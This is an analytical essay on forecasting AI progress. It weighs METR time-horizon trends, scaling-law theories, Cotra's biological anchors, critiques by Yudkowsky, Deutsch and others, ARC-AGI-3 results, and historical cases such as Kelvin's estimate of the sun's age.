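*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists time horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR estimated in March 2025 that the horizon had doubled every 207 days since 2019. In January 2026, METR released a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, and estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024.

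The choice between these figures matters a great deal. The table takes the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, about five hours at its release in November 2025, and projects it two years ahead. The middle row uses a newer figure of 3.6 months, which *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) attributes to METR's November 2026 update.

| Doubling time | Growth over two years | Horizon in November 2027 |
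|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 12 times | 58 hours, or a week and a half of full-time work |
| 3.6 months | 100 times | 500 hours, or three months |
| 89 days | 295 times | 1,470 hours, or nine months |

So far the faster trends have done better. Faisal, citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Astra came out roughly nine months after Opus 4.5. By then, the trend doubling every 207 days would have reached 13 hours, and the one doubling every 89 days would have reached 45 hours. The report is second-hand. METR had also added much longer tasks by then, so the old and new measurements are not strictly comparable.

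Relying on the slower trend has already led a careful forecaster to underestimate progress. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, writes that in January she expected a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, a little above the long-run trend, and put her 80th percentile at 40 hours. By early March she considered her forecast much too conservative. If the reported horizon of a working week is right, models reached her 80th percentile months before the end of the year.

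Her mistake doesn't show that the 89-day rate will last. That rate comes from two years of data, and METR (2026) found that the estimated trend was sensitive to the mix of tasks. A graph that starts in 2024 also starts near the beginning of a new kind of model, just as a superconducting record that starts in 1986 begins with the cuprates.

### Why the longest readings are unreliable

In its running list of results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the Time Horizon 1.1 tasks. To measure a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model can do and harder ones that the model usually can't. In January METR raised the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31, but it had timed people on only five of the 31 and had to estimate the times for the rest. METR (2026) wrote in a progress report that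 even this larger set was "nearly saturated" by February.

Thirty-one tasks would be a small sample even if people had completed all of them. If the tasks were equally long and a model solved half, its score could easily have fallen anywhere between 32 and 68 per cent by chance alone. If the model's 80 per cent horizon is a fifth of its 50 per cent horizon, that range corresponds on METR's curve to 50 per cent horizons from less than half the length of the tasks to more than twice it. When a model solves nearly every task, the curve crosses 50 per cent at a length beyond the longest task, so the measurement becomes an extrapolation.

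The 95 per cent confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the slower doubling time, the two ends are about two years of progress apart. Lee reports that METR's David Rein told readers, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

### Tasks with a clear answer and tasks without one

Some critics object to the scale itself. *The latest AI scaling graph* praises METR's tasks but calls human working time a flawed measure of difficulty. It notes that models struggled to circle the r's in "strawberry", which takes a person seconds. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin adds that METR timed a small and biased sample of people. He and METR both point out that software marks every answer, the tasks involve no other agents, and few of them penalize mistakes.

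Newer evidence supports part of this criticism. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's November update, which includes more open-ended work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

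Records of real work show progress, but from a much lower level. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent at writing the code that serves models to users.

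*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses such records to argue that METR's graph badly overstates what AI can do. It calculates that models reach 80 per cent success only on tasks of about 9 minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI, while estimates based on METR's scale are 33 to 41 times longer. It also finds that OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon has grown far more slowly than in the forecasts.

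The slow growth depends partly on the choice of 80 per cent. If we draw METR's curve through OpenAI's two figures for March, and again through those for October, the 50 per cent horizon rises from about 50 minutes to over two hours, doubling roughly every five months. On the same curves, the 80 per cent horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. Two points are too few to fix a curve, and the shorter times lie well outside the measured range, but the calculation shows how the same progress can look fast or slow. The 50 per cent figure is more useful to someone who can easily check the work and try again, and the 80 per cent figure is more useful to someone who can't.

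### What an explanation of scaling would allow

With a theory of why scaling works, a forecaster would know what to watch for. In 2023 Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed that a model learns many separate skills, each of which it either has or lacks, starting with the ones it needs most often. Almost every page requires ending a sentence, so a model would learn that before the notation of an obscure board game, which very few pages require.

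Suppose a model needs its kth most common skill with a frequency proportional to k^−(α+1). Once it has learned the first n skills, the remaining error comes from the rarer ones, whose total frequency is roughly proportional to n^−α. If each skill takes the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the total number of parameters, N, and the removable error falls as N^−α, as in the scaling law.

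This would explain how the average error can fall smoothly while particular abilities appear suddenly. Learning one more skill barely changes the average, but a test may require that skill. Michaud's team saw this pattern in networks trained on hundreds of artificial tasks whose frequencies they had set. Their evidence from real language is less direct.

The theory also implies that if a model must see a skill in use a certain number of times to learn it, the exponent for data, β, should be α/(α + 1). Hoffmann's α of 0.34 implies 0.25, fairly close to his β of 0.28. The refitted α of 0.35 implies 0.26, but the refitted β is 0.37. So whether this theory looks right depends partly on which constants are used.

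According to Michaud's theory, the curve should continue as long as models have rarer skills left to learn and enough examples to learn them from. It would bend if developers ran out of fresh text, or if the rarer skills were less common than the pattern implies. Models might never learn a skill that people don't write down. Even a forecaster who accepted the theory would need a list of the skills and their frequencies to know which ability came next.

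In 2020, Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan offered a geometrical explanation in which a model divides the space of possible texts into small regions, and more parameters make the regions smaller. If the texts really vary in d dimensions, they derive an exponent of about 4/d. With 12 dimensions, halving the removable error takes 2^(12/4), or 8, times as many parameters, but with 40 dimensions it takes about 1,000 times as many. This explanation doesn't rely on a list of skills that could run out, so error should keep falling along the curve until there is too little data or it reaches the floor E. The slope would change if developers switched to data with a different number of dimensions.

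Both theories concern errors in predicting text, so neither would justify extending METR's graph. In 2025, Toby Ord suggested a model of that graph that assumes an AI system has a constant chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute of a task. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then 2^(−t/h), where h is the horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the horizon therefore means halving the rate of mistakes, and the trend would continue only if engineers kept halving that rate at the same pace. The trend would steepen if models became able to detect and correct their own mistakes, since long tasks would then be little harder than short ones.

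OpenAI's figures don't fit this model well. If a system succeeds on 46 per cent of tasks of a certain length, it should succeed on about 21 per cent (0.46²) of tasks twice as long, but OpenAI reports 35 per cent. One likely reason is that the agents find some kinds of work easy at any length and others hard even in short tasks.

### Erdil's argument from difficulty

A forecaster may also ask how hard a task is in itself, regardless of what AI can do now. In *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Epoch AI, 2025), Erdil accepts that extrapolation works well for the rate of progress on tasks AI can already do a little, but argues that it fails for tasks AI can't yet do, which he expects to bring most of the future economic gains.

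Erdil's evidence is that people keep mistaking the AI of their day for AI in general. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated which jobs computers could take over. They assumed that a programmer would have to write rules for every contingency, shortly before systems that learn from examples made this unnecessary. Economists later described AI as a technology for making predictions, until models began to write and draw. Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could do omits programming, mathematics and answering questions.

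Erdil starts instead from the human brain, which shows that a physical system can do every intellectual task that people perform. He estimates that the brain does about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a person's brain has done about 10²⁴ by the age of 30. Developers can already match both numbers and, for most tasks, the amount of data a person sees. The missing ingredient, in this report's terms, is an algorithm that learns as well as a brain does.

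Erdil estimates when someone will find the brain's algorithm by assuming that evolution used at most 10⁴⁵ operations to find it. He estimates that people have used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ operations so far and expects the total to grow a thousandfold by 2030. He treats each tenfold increase between today's total and 10⁴⁵ as equally likely to be the one that brings success. The growth by 2030 covers three of about fifteen such increases, which gives a 20 per cent chance. He halves this to 10 per cent because the model may be wrong, but he thinks the true figure is significantly higher because developers can compensate for a worse algorithm with more computing.

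The case that the algorithm exists is strong. The case for the date is much weaker, because it assumes equal chances for each tenfold increase. Like Laplace's, this assumption reflects ignorance, and nothing about brains supports it. If the search needed at most 10³⁶ operations, the same reasoning would give a probability of 50 per cent instead of 20.

People who forecast AI from the brain's computing resources have also made large errors. In 1988, Hans Moravec estimated that a machine would need ten trillion operations a second to match a brain, and expected a supercomputer to reach that speed by 2010. Supercomputers passed it in the early 2000s, but nobody knew how to make one think like a person. In a 2021 essay, Yudkowsky called this method "the trick that never works", arguing that brains and computers use their resources too differently for the comparison to predict a date. Cotra made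 a more elaborate estimate of this kind in 2020, with a median of about 2050, and revised it to 2040 two years later.

Erdil partly answers Moravec's case by counting the algorithm as a separate requirement. His approach also did well when he argued that scientific reasoning might be easier for AI than seeing and moving, since evolution has had little time to make people good at science. Genewein and colleagues list a proof about the equations of fluid flow and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts among AI systems' output in 2026. But mathematicians can often check a proof by computer, and the models METR tested did badly when they had to design useful tests, so "science" may be too broad a category.

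Comparing forecast scores would be a hard way to settle the argument. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models largely drafted, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) find regularity in scaling laws but complain that the field has no body of resolved forecasts to check calibration against.

### The discoveries already in the trend

A smooth graph of AI progress reflects discoveries that nobody could have described when the graph began. Genewein and colleagues divide the growth behind it into three parts. Each year, computing power per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.5, spending on computing grows by a factor of 2.5, and better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given result by a factor of 3. Together these multiply "effective compute" by about 11 each year. The table shows how long a thousandfold increase would take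 if some of this growth stopped.

| What continues | Time for a thousandfold increase |
|---|---|
| All three | 3 years |
| Cheaper computing and better algorithms | 4.6 years |
| Cheaper computing and more spending | 5.2 years |
| Cheaper computing only | 17 years |

Anyone who extends the full trend therefore assumes that researchers will keep finding better algorithms at the same rate. Genewein and colleagues attribute most past gains to many small improvements rather than a few breakthroughs, which makes the assumption safer, as the same pattern did for computer chips.

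The rise in METR's horizon looks less like the sum of many small improvements. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* reports that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had nearly the same loss after their initial training on text, yet the horizon rose from about 4 minutes to 6 hours. A scaling law for loss would have missed nearly all of that gain. The losses may not be perfectly comparable, since OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens and tested the models on little data. But most of the gain seems to have come from what developers did after the initial training, especially from building *reasoning models*, which learn by reinforcement (reward for successful answers) to work through a problem before replying.

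Part of that gain may not be repeatable. If a company raises reinforcement learning from 1 per cent of its computing to 50 per cent, it gets a fiftyfold increase on top of the growth in its total computing, but it can't multiply that share by fifty again. *METR Time Horizons* therefore predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027. Faisal's figure of 3.6 months shows no clear slowdown by November 2026. One possible reason is that the loss after initial training had begun to fall again with GPT-5.3, so an older source of progress had revived.

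The rate of discovery could also rise if AI systems do more of the research. METR examined this possibility in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR found that scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

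Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports a rival analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. If they are right, the acceleration should fade when spending growth slows, whereas if METR is right, discoveries may come faster than the old trend implies.

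## Arguments over whether a missing ingredient will be found

A forecaster who has no trend to extend, or doesn't trust the one available, needs another reason to think a missing ingredient will or won't be found.

### Birds, stars and brains

One popular reason for optimism is that nature already does what people are trying to do. Birds fly, stars run on nuclear fusion and brains think. The argument needs three premises:

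1. Something in nature produces the result.
2. People could produce it too, in a form they can use, if they knew how.
3. People will keep searching until they find out how.

For fusion, the second premise is the weakest, because the fact that fusion powers the sun doesn't show that a machine small enough to build can produce more energy than it uses. The sun is 330,000 times as massive as the earth, and its gravity holds its fuel together. Yet a cubic metre at its centre releases only about 280 watts, roughly the body heat of three people. That is far too little for a power station, so engineers heat their fuel to more than 100 million degrees, several times hotter than the centre of the sun, and confine it with magnets or crush it with lasers. In 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California got 3.15 megajoules from a fuel pellet by firing 2.05 megajoules of laser light at it, but the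 lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid.

Birds were better evidence that aeroplanes were possible. Many inventors copied them by building machines with flapping wings, but the Wright brothers succeeded with fixed wings and propellers.

The case for the second premise is strongest for brains. Deutsch argues in his 2012 essay *Creative blocks* that the laws of physics imply that artificial intelligence is possible. A general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can simulate any physical process as accurately as we like, and a brain is a physical object. The simulation might be far too slow to use, but the brain runs on about 20 watts, so thinking does not require enormous energy.

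There is no natural example of a room-temperature superconductor. Some hydrogen compounds superconduct near room temperature, but only under pressures too high for engineers to use. Optimists therefore argue that no known law of nature forbids a superconductor that works at room temperature and ordinary pressure. This argument is weak because a law not yet discovered might forbid one. In 1900 no known law forbade travel faster than light, but Einstein's special theory of relativity ruled it out in 1905.

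### Obstacles that fell

Optimists also point to obstacles that people have already overcome. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a recent case. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet published ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that require the solver to work out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. The best program in a 2020 competition solved about 20 per cent of the hidden puzzles by brute-force search. Language models grew enormously over the next four years but still did badly. OpenAI's reasoning models then began to solve the puzzles in late 2024. On this account, researchers had found an ingredient that earlier models lacked.

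The weakest premise in this argument is that the remaining obstacles resemble the ones already overcome. Suppose a field starts with 100 obstacles. Fifty are easy, with a 20 per cent chance each year of being overcome, and fifty are hard, with a 1 per cent chance. After ten years, researchers will have overcome about half of them. In the next ten, they will overcome only about 18 per cent of the rest, rather than the half that the first decade's rate would suggest, because most of the remaining obstacles are hard. If the goal requires overcoming all of them, the early successes are of little use in predicting when it will be reached.

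### Many people are searching

The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas asked in 1922 whether inventions are inevitable. They listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, such as calculus (Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz) and natural selection (Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace). In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton reported on 264 such cases, of which 179 involved two people, 51 involved three and 17 involved four. He thought many discoveries made by one person would also have been made by others if they had not heard the news and stopped.

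The list of discoveries made twice is good evidence that many discoveries don't depend on one genius. If Darwin had died on his voyage, biologists would still have had Wallace's theory. This supports predictions that a discovery will be made, but only for discoveries that are already within reach, because the list leaves out everything that people looked for and never found.

Even discoveries within reach can go unmade for a while. The historian Derek de Solla Price illustrated this in 1963 with an orchard of a thousand ripe apples and a thousand blindfolded pickers, each of whom reaches for one apple at random. About 26 per cent of the apples have two or more pickers, but 37 per cent have none. In this model, the average number of pickers per apple is three times the ratio of triple to double discoveries. That ratio is 51/179 in Merton's figures, so the average is about 0.85, and about 43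 per cent of the apples (e^−0.85) go unpicked.

Nobody should take the 43 per cent literally, because scientists don't search blindly and can return to discoveries they missed. But the model shows that many discoveries can be missed even when double discoveries are frequent. Thousands of physicists began studying cuprates after 1986, and forty years later they still have no accepted theory of them.

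### A date from the brain

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to use the brain both to show that AI is possible and to estimate when it would arrive. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) is about transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated how much computing it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020, and then when somebody would be able to afford it.

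Her central estimate was that a brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. She assumed that an artificial system would need ten times as many, and that the ratio of operations to parameters would be similar to that in existing networks. This gave a model with about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses (connections between nerve cells). The computing needed for training is then

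F × H × K·P^α

where F is the number of operations for each second of the model's experience, P is the number of parameters, and K·P^α is the number of examples that a model of that size needs. H is the *effective horizon length*, roughly how many seconds of experience it takes to tell whether the model has done well.

Researchers could estimate K and α from smaller models, but nobody knew H, the time a model needs to get useful feedback. That might be seconds or minutes for a model that answers customers' telephone calls, but years for a model with the abilities that natural selection gave people, because human generations take years. Cotra considered everything from one second to several years plausible, and called this her biggest source of uncertainty. A year contains about 32 million seconds, so the choice of H moved her median estimate from about 10³¹ operations to about 10³⁸.

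GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, Cotra expected effective compute to grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of 10.7. The table shows how long it would take, at each rate, to get from GPT-3's training compute to her two figures.

| Operations needed | At 3.6 times a year | At 10.7 times a year |
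|---|---|---|
| 10³¹ | 14 years | 8 years |
| 10³⁸ | 27 years | 15 years |

These times are probably too short because growth that fast can't continue indefinitely. But they show that the growth rate mattered about as much as the horizon length, which Cotra had worried about far more. In *Biological Anchors*, she added other comparisons, including one with all the computing done by brains during evolution, and arrived at a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100.

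Yudkowsky replied in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), which he wrote mostly as imaginary conversations with forecasters. He agrees that somebody will build AGI eventually, because brains show that the problem has a solution and people keep working on it. But he thinks the date depends on how much computing power people have, which follows a steady trend, and on two things that don't: how much people know about designing minds, and how much computing power is needed at each level of knowledge.

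He objects that brains and computers use their resources too differently to be compared, and illustrates this by imagining a forecast based on energy. Nobody would predict AGI for the year engineers could supply a computer with the 20 watts a brain uses. The analogy is somewhat unfair, since extra computing measurably improves a model and merely wasting more electricity does not. But he is right that measuring two things in the same unit doesn't make them comparable.

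His best point is that an estimate based on present methods will probably be too high, because researchers find more efficient methods and rarely forget old ones. A forecaster can know this without knowing what the new methods will be. According to the essay, Yudkowsky rejected an estimate in 2006 based on the computing used by evolution because he thought it was far too high, although he had not foreseen which method would replace evolutionary search.

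Cotra's defenders answered that this makes her estimate useful as a limit, because if the methods of 2020 would be enough by about 2050, better methods can only bring the date forward. This argument assumes that the 2020 methods would eventually work, which people who think something essential is missing deny. Cotra gave a 10 per cent probability to the possibility that all her estimates based on biology were much too low.

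Events have so far supported Yudkowsky about the direction of the error in Cotra's forecast, and Cotra about how to measure progress. She expected better algorithms to reduce the computing needed by a factor of about 1.3 a year, but *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* puts the actual factor at 3. She had said she spent less time on this number than on the other main parts of her model. The same retrospective finds that most progress since 2020 came from more computing and steadily better algorithms, without the revolution in methods that Yudkowsky seemed to expect.

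### Climbing a hill to reach the sky

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI from the 1960s onwards, thought that progress of this kind need not lead to the goal. He took up the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel's objection to the *first-step fallacy*, the mistake of treating an early success as the first of a series of steps that ends in the desired result. Someone who climbs a hill is nearer the sky, but should not expect to reach it by climbing further.

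Dreyfus had a good case against the AI of his day. Researchers wrote programs that followed explicit rules, and these programs proved theorems and solved puzzles, but their early successes were a poor guide to which method would work. Machines eventually learned to write fluent English mostly from examples rather than by following ever more rules.

Dreyfus was less successful when he named things that computers would not do. The computer scientist Seymour Papert mocked him in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), writing that the best of the difficulties Dreyfus raised was that a computer could not be expected to move a mechanical arm fast enough to play ping-pong. Papert's summary is hostile, but in 2024 a robot built by Google DeepMind beat every beginner it played at table tennis, though it lost to the advanced players.

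The first-step fallacy is therefore a warning about a particular method. It doesn't rule out other methods, and early success can still be evidence that a method will work. Suppose a forecaster thinks a method has a 50 per cent chance of leading to the goal, and that if it does, it will certainly solve some early problem. If a dead-end method would have a 90 per cent chance of solving that problem too, success should raise the forecaster's probability only to 53 per cent. If a dead-end method would have only a 10 per cent chance, success should raise the probability to 91 per cent. Someone who thinks that language models are a dead end should therefore name things that a dead-end method would be unlikely to do.

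### Deutsch's missing theory

Deutsch accepts that AGI is possible but thinks nobody has begun to make progress towards it. A summary of one of his talks, published by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, lists the claims that AGI is inevitable but very hard, that there is no sign that it is imminent, and that progress in AI is not progress in AGI. If "inevitable" means that somebody will build an AGI, the first claim is of the sort he calls prophecy when others make it.

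His argument in *Creative blocks* is that programmers can specify most abilities before they write the program. They can say what a chess program should do because they know what counts as a legal move and as a win. What sets people apart is the ability to create new explanations, and nobody can specify those in advance without already having them. So, he argues, we first need a theory of how people create knowledge, and only then can we write a program that does it. The argument can be set out in three steps:

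1. General intelligence is the ability to create new explanations.
2. Nobody can program an ability without a theory of how it works.
3. Nobody has a theory of how people create explanations.

Few people would dispute the third step. The first is partly a matter of definition, but it makes the ability hard to detect. Deutsch says in Sana Labs' *David Deutsch* that *Homo erectus* and the Neanderthals must have been able to create explanations, because they made technology too complicated to have come from genes alone. He asks why that creativity took so long to achieve more. If creative beings could live for hundreds of thousands of years while inventing very little, a shortage of new explanations from a machine would not show that it lacked the ability.

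Deutsch has nevertheless accepted a test of general intelligence. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked him whether he would be convinced if a future GPT-8 worked out a theory of quantum gravity, which physicists have sought for decades, and could explain why it chose the problem and how it solved it. Deutsch said he would, according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*. Although passing would be strong evidence of general intelligence, failing would be little evidence against it, because no person has passed either.

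### Building something before understanding it

The second step in Deutsch's argument is the easiest to attack, because people have often built things before they understood them. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of mines in 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot published the first theory of how much work a heat engine can do. Edward Jenner vaccinated people against smallpox in 1796 without knowing that viruses existed.

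Other inventions seem to have needed the theory first. It is hard to imagine anyone building a nuclear reactor by stacking up different metals to see what happened. Szilard and his successors had to know about neutrons to know what to look for. The difference is largely in how much a builder can learn from a partial success. A bad steam engine still pumps some water, so its builder can change a valve and see whether it pumps more. But a pile of the wrong metal, or too small a pile of the right one, produces no power.

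Deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, is more like the steam engine, because engineers can measure each small improvement. Language models can translate a paragraph, though programmers still can't write out the rules the models use. This is a counterexample to the claim that someone must understand an ability before building a machine that has it.

Deutsch can reply that the procedure requires a score, and nobody knows how to score an explanation that nobody has thought of. That is a serious difficulty for engineers, but evolution had no score for explanations either. It favoured animals that left more descendants, and human creativity emerged. So creativity can come from a process that involves no understanding of it and does not select for it directly.

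Evolution is weaker evidence about how easily this can happen. People can ask the question only on a planet where it happened, even if it fails on nearly every other planet with life. Evolution also had billions of years. The example of evolution refutes the strict version of Deutsch's second step, but someone could still argue that engineers without a theory will take far too long.

### What researchers think AI lacks

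Many researchers agree with Deutsch that something is missing, but they disagree on what it is. In March 2025 the AAAI, an association of AI researchers, published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. Of those who answered the question, 76 per cent thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. The question did not define "current approaches", and someone who answered "very unlikely" might still have expected researchers to find the missing method within five years.

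Yann LeCun, who helped develop modern neural networks, announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta to start a company. He said its systems would understand the physical world, remember, reason and plan. He doubts that a model can learn to do these things mainly by predicting text. The psychologist Gary Marcus has long made a related criticism. In *The illusion of Generative AI, the insanity of massive bets on hyperscaling*, he calls for *world models*, which are internal representations of how things behave, and for *neurosymbolic* AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules.

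Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that useful AI agents were about a decade away. One of several problems, he said, is that a model can't keep learning after its training, so an agent doesn't remember what a user taught it yesterday. Karpathy thought researchers could and would solve these problems, but more slowly than many of his colleagues expected.

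Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, researchers at Anthropic, were more optimistic in an interview with Patel in May 2025. They said that even if algorithms stopped improving, AI could take over most white-collar work within about five years, as long as companies collected enough data on each kind of job. On this view, the missing ingredient is data, which people already know how to get.

Each of these positions is a prediction about discoveries that nobody has made. Someone who says "something essential is missing" is predicting that no system built with known methods will do certain things, however large it becomes. A test of that prediction has to specify which methods count as known, what the system must do, and by when. Deutsch has accepted the test in the first row of the table. The other rows give possible tests that fit what each person has said.

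| Who | What is missing | What would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Deutsch | A theory of how people create explanations | A system built without one solves quantum gravity and explains why it chose the problem |
| LeCun | An understanding of the physical world that text can't provide | A model trained almost entirely on text controls a robot in unfamiliar homes as well as a person could |
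| Marcus | Explicit symbols and world models | A neural network with no such parts added to it reasons reliably through long, unfamiliar problems |
| Karpathy | The ability to keep learning, among other things | Before the early 2030s, an agent learns a new job over several months as an employee would |
| Douglas and Bricken | Data about each kind of office work | By mid-2030, companies have plenty of data but AI still can't do most office jobs |

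The hardest part to settle is what counts as a known method. Reasoning models appeared in 2024, and *ARC-AGI-3* describes them as a new paradigm built on a key innovation. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* treats the same change as a kink in the graph, too small to count as a revolution. A sceptic can cite the first description as evidence that language models needed a missing ingredient, and an optimist can cite the second as evidence that they only needed a refinement. Unless the two agree beforehand on a list of known methods, both can claim they were right.

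### ARC-AGI-3

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a test that could clearly refute one claim about what AI lacks. It consists of small games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player isn't told the rules or the aim and has to discover both by pressing a few keys or clicking on cells, then win in as few moves as possible. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only the games that at least two of them finished. "Humans can solve 100 per cent" therefore means that every game was solved by at least two of the people who tried it, not that everyone can solve them all.

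A completed level earns a score of

min(1.15, h/a)²

where a is the number of actions the AI took and h is the number taken by a typical person who completed the level. An AI that needs twice as many actions as the person gets 25 per cent for that level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1 per cent. Later levels count for more, and unfinished ones score nothing.

When the benchmark was released, the best score was 0.50 per cent, by Claude Opus 4.6. *ARC-AGI-3* argued that reasoning models work well only where they already have plenty of knowledge and can check their answers exactly, whereas people can reason about unfamiliar things. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra got that score on the foundation's Standard harness, which lets a model keep only the notes it chooses to write. A harness is the software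 that shows the game to the model and sends back its moves. On a second harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations, Astra scored 99.9 per cent.

Many reports compare the 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent scored by the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these scores came from different harnesses, and that the fair comparison is between 62.7 and 7.8 per cent. The choice of harness had already affected Sol's results. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official harness. Sol completed all six levels when its earlier reasoning was preserved and long conversations were condensed.

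So a very low score in March partly reflected models losing track of what they had worked out, not just a lack of intelligence. But a better harness did not raise scores on every game. With one that researchers had designed using a few of the public games, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a version of one game and stayed at 0 on another.

Before the release, the ARC Prize foundation had also wrongly expected that an AI able to finish the games would still need many more actions than people do. On the second harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. Sceptics who thought in March that AI could not explore an unfamiliar game, work out its aim and win efficiently have had to give up that claim.

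People who said a new ingredient was needed can still say so, because outsiders don't know everything OpenAI changed between its models, and one of the changes may have been that ingredient. For the same reason, optimists can't use the score to show that known methods were enough. They can say that a gap that looked enormous in March had mostly closed by September, and that anyone who took the March score as a sign of a distant limit was wrong.

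Training on similar games could also explain Astra's success. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that developers can generate millions of puzzles like those in a test and train a model on them. The foundation believes something like this happened with its first two tests, whether or not anyone intended it. To make this harder, the foundation made the private games of ARC-AGI-3 unlike the public ones. Astra's success on the private games is therefore better evidence of a general ability than a high score on the public ones would be, though it doesn't rule out training on similar games.

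Marcus could find support in how Astra played. It wrote its notes in a compact code that recorded where objects were and which actions changed them. With access to a computer, it also wrote programs to model the games and search for solutions. These are symbols and world models of the kind Marcus says AI needs. But an optimist can answer that the model came up with the notation itself, so engineers may not need to build such parts in. Who is right depends on whether Marcus is claiming that AI must use symbols or that people must design the parts that handle them.

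The score does not prove that AGI has arrived. The foundation said when it released the test that even a perfect score would not prove this, and ARC Prize repeated the point after Astra's result. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most scientific research. The result doesn't refute Deutsch's claim either, since winning a game someone else designed is very different from choosing a problem in physics and explaining why it matters.

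The foundation now wants to test open-ended innovation, and it describes the gap between AI and people as a moving target. Such tests are a sensible way to look for what AI still can't do. But people can nearly always find another task that AI fails. Each new gap is therefore weak evidence that something essential is missing, unless the sceptic says which success would change their mind.

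## How past forecasts of this kind turned out

Some forecasts that depended on discoveries not yet made are now old enough to check. Two of the best-known were wrong, one too pessimistic and the other too optimistic. Lord Kelvin badly underestimated how long the sun could shine because nobody yet knew what heated it. Physicists who promised fusion power expected it decades too soon.

### Kelvin's limit on the age of the sun

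William Thomson, the Glasgow physicist who later became Lord Kelvin, first estimated the sun's age in 1854. He supposed that a steady fall of meteors kept it hot, and concluded that it had shone for little more than 32,000 years (Kragh 2016, *The Source of Solar Energy, ca. 1840-1910*). By 1862 he thought instead that the sun got its heat when smaller bodies fell together to form it, and that it had probably shone for less than 100 million years and almost certainly for less than 500 million.

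Kelvin reached this limit by elimination. The most energetic chemical reaction he knew of would have kept the sun hot for only 3,000 years, while gravity could easily have done so for 20 million. He wrote that nobody could conceive of any other natural explanation. This kind of reasoning is vulnerable to what Stanford calls unconceived alternatives, explanations that nobody has thought of yet.

Yet Kelvin allowed for his own ignorance in one place. At the end of his 1862 essay, which he reprinted in 1889 with his lecture *On the Sun's Heat*, he predicted that the sun would become too cold to support human life within some millions of years, unless creation held "sources now unknown to us".

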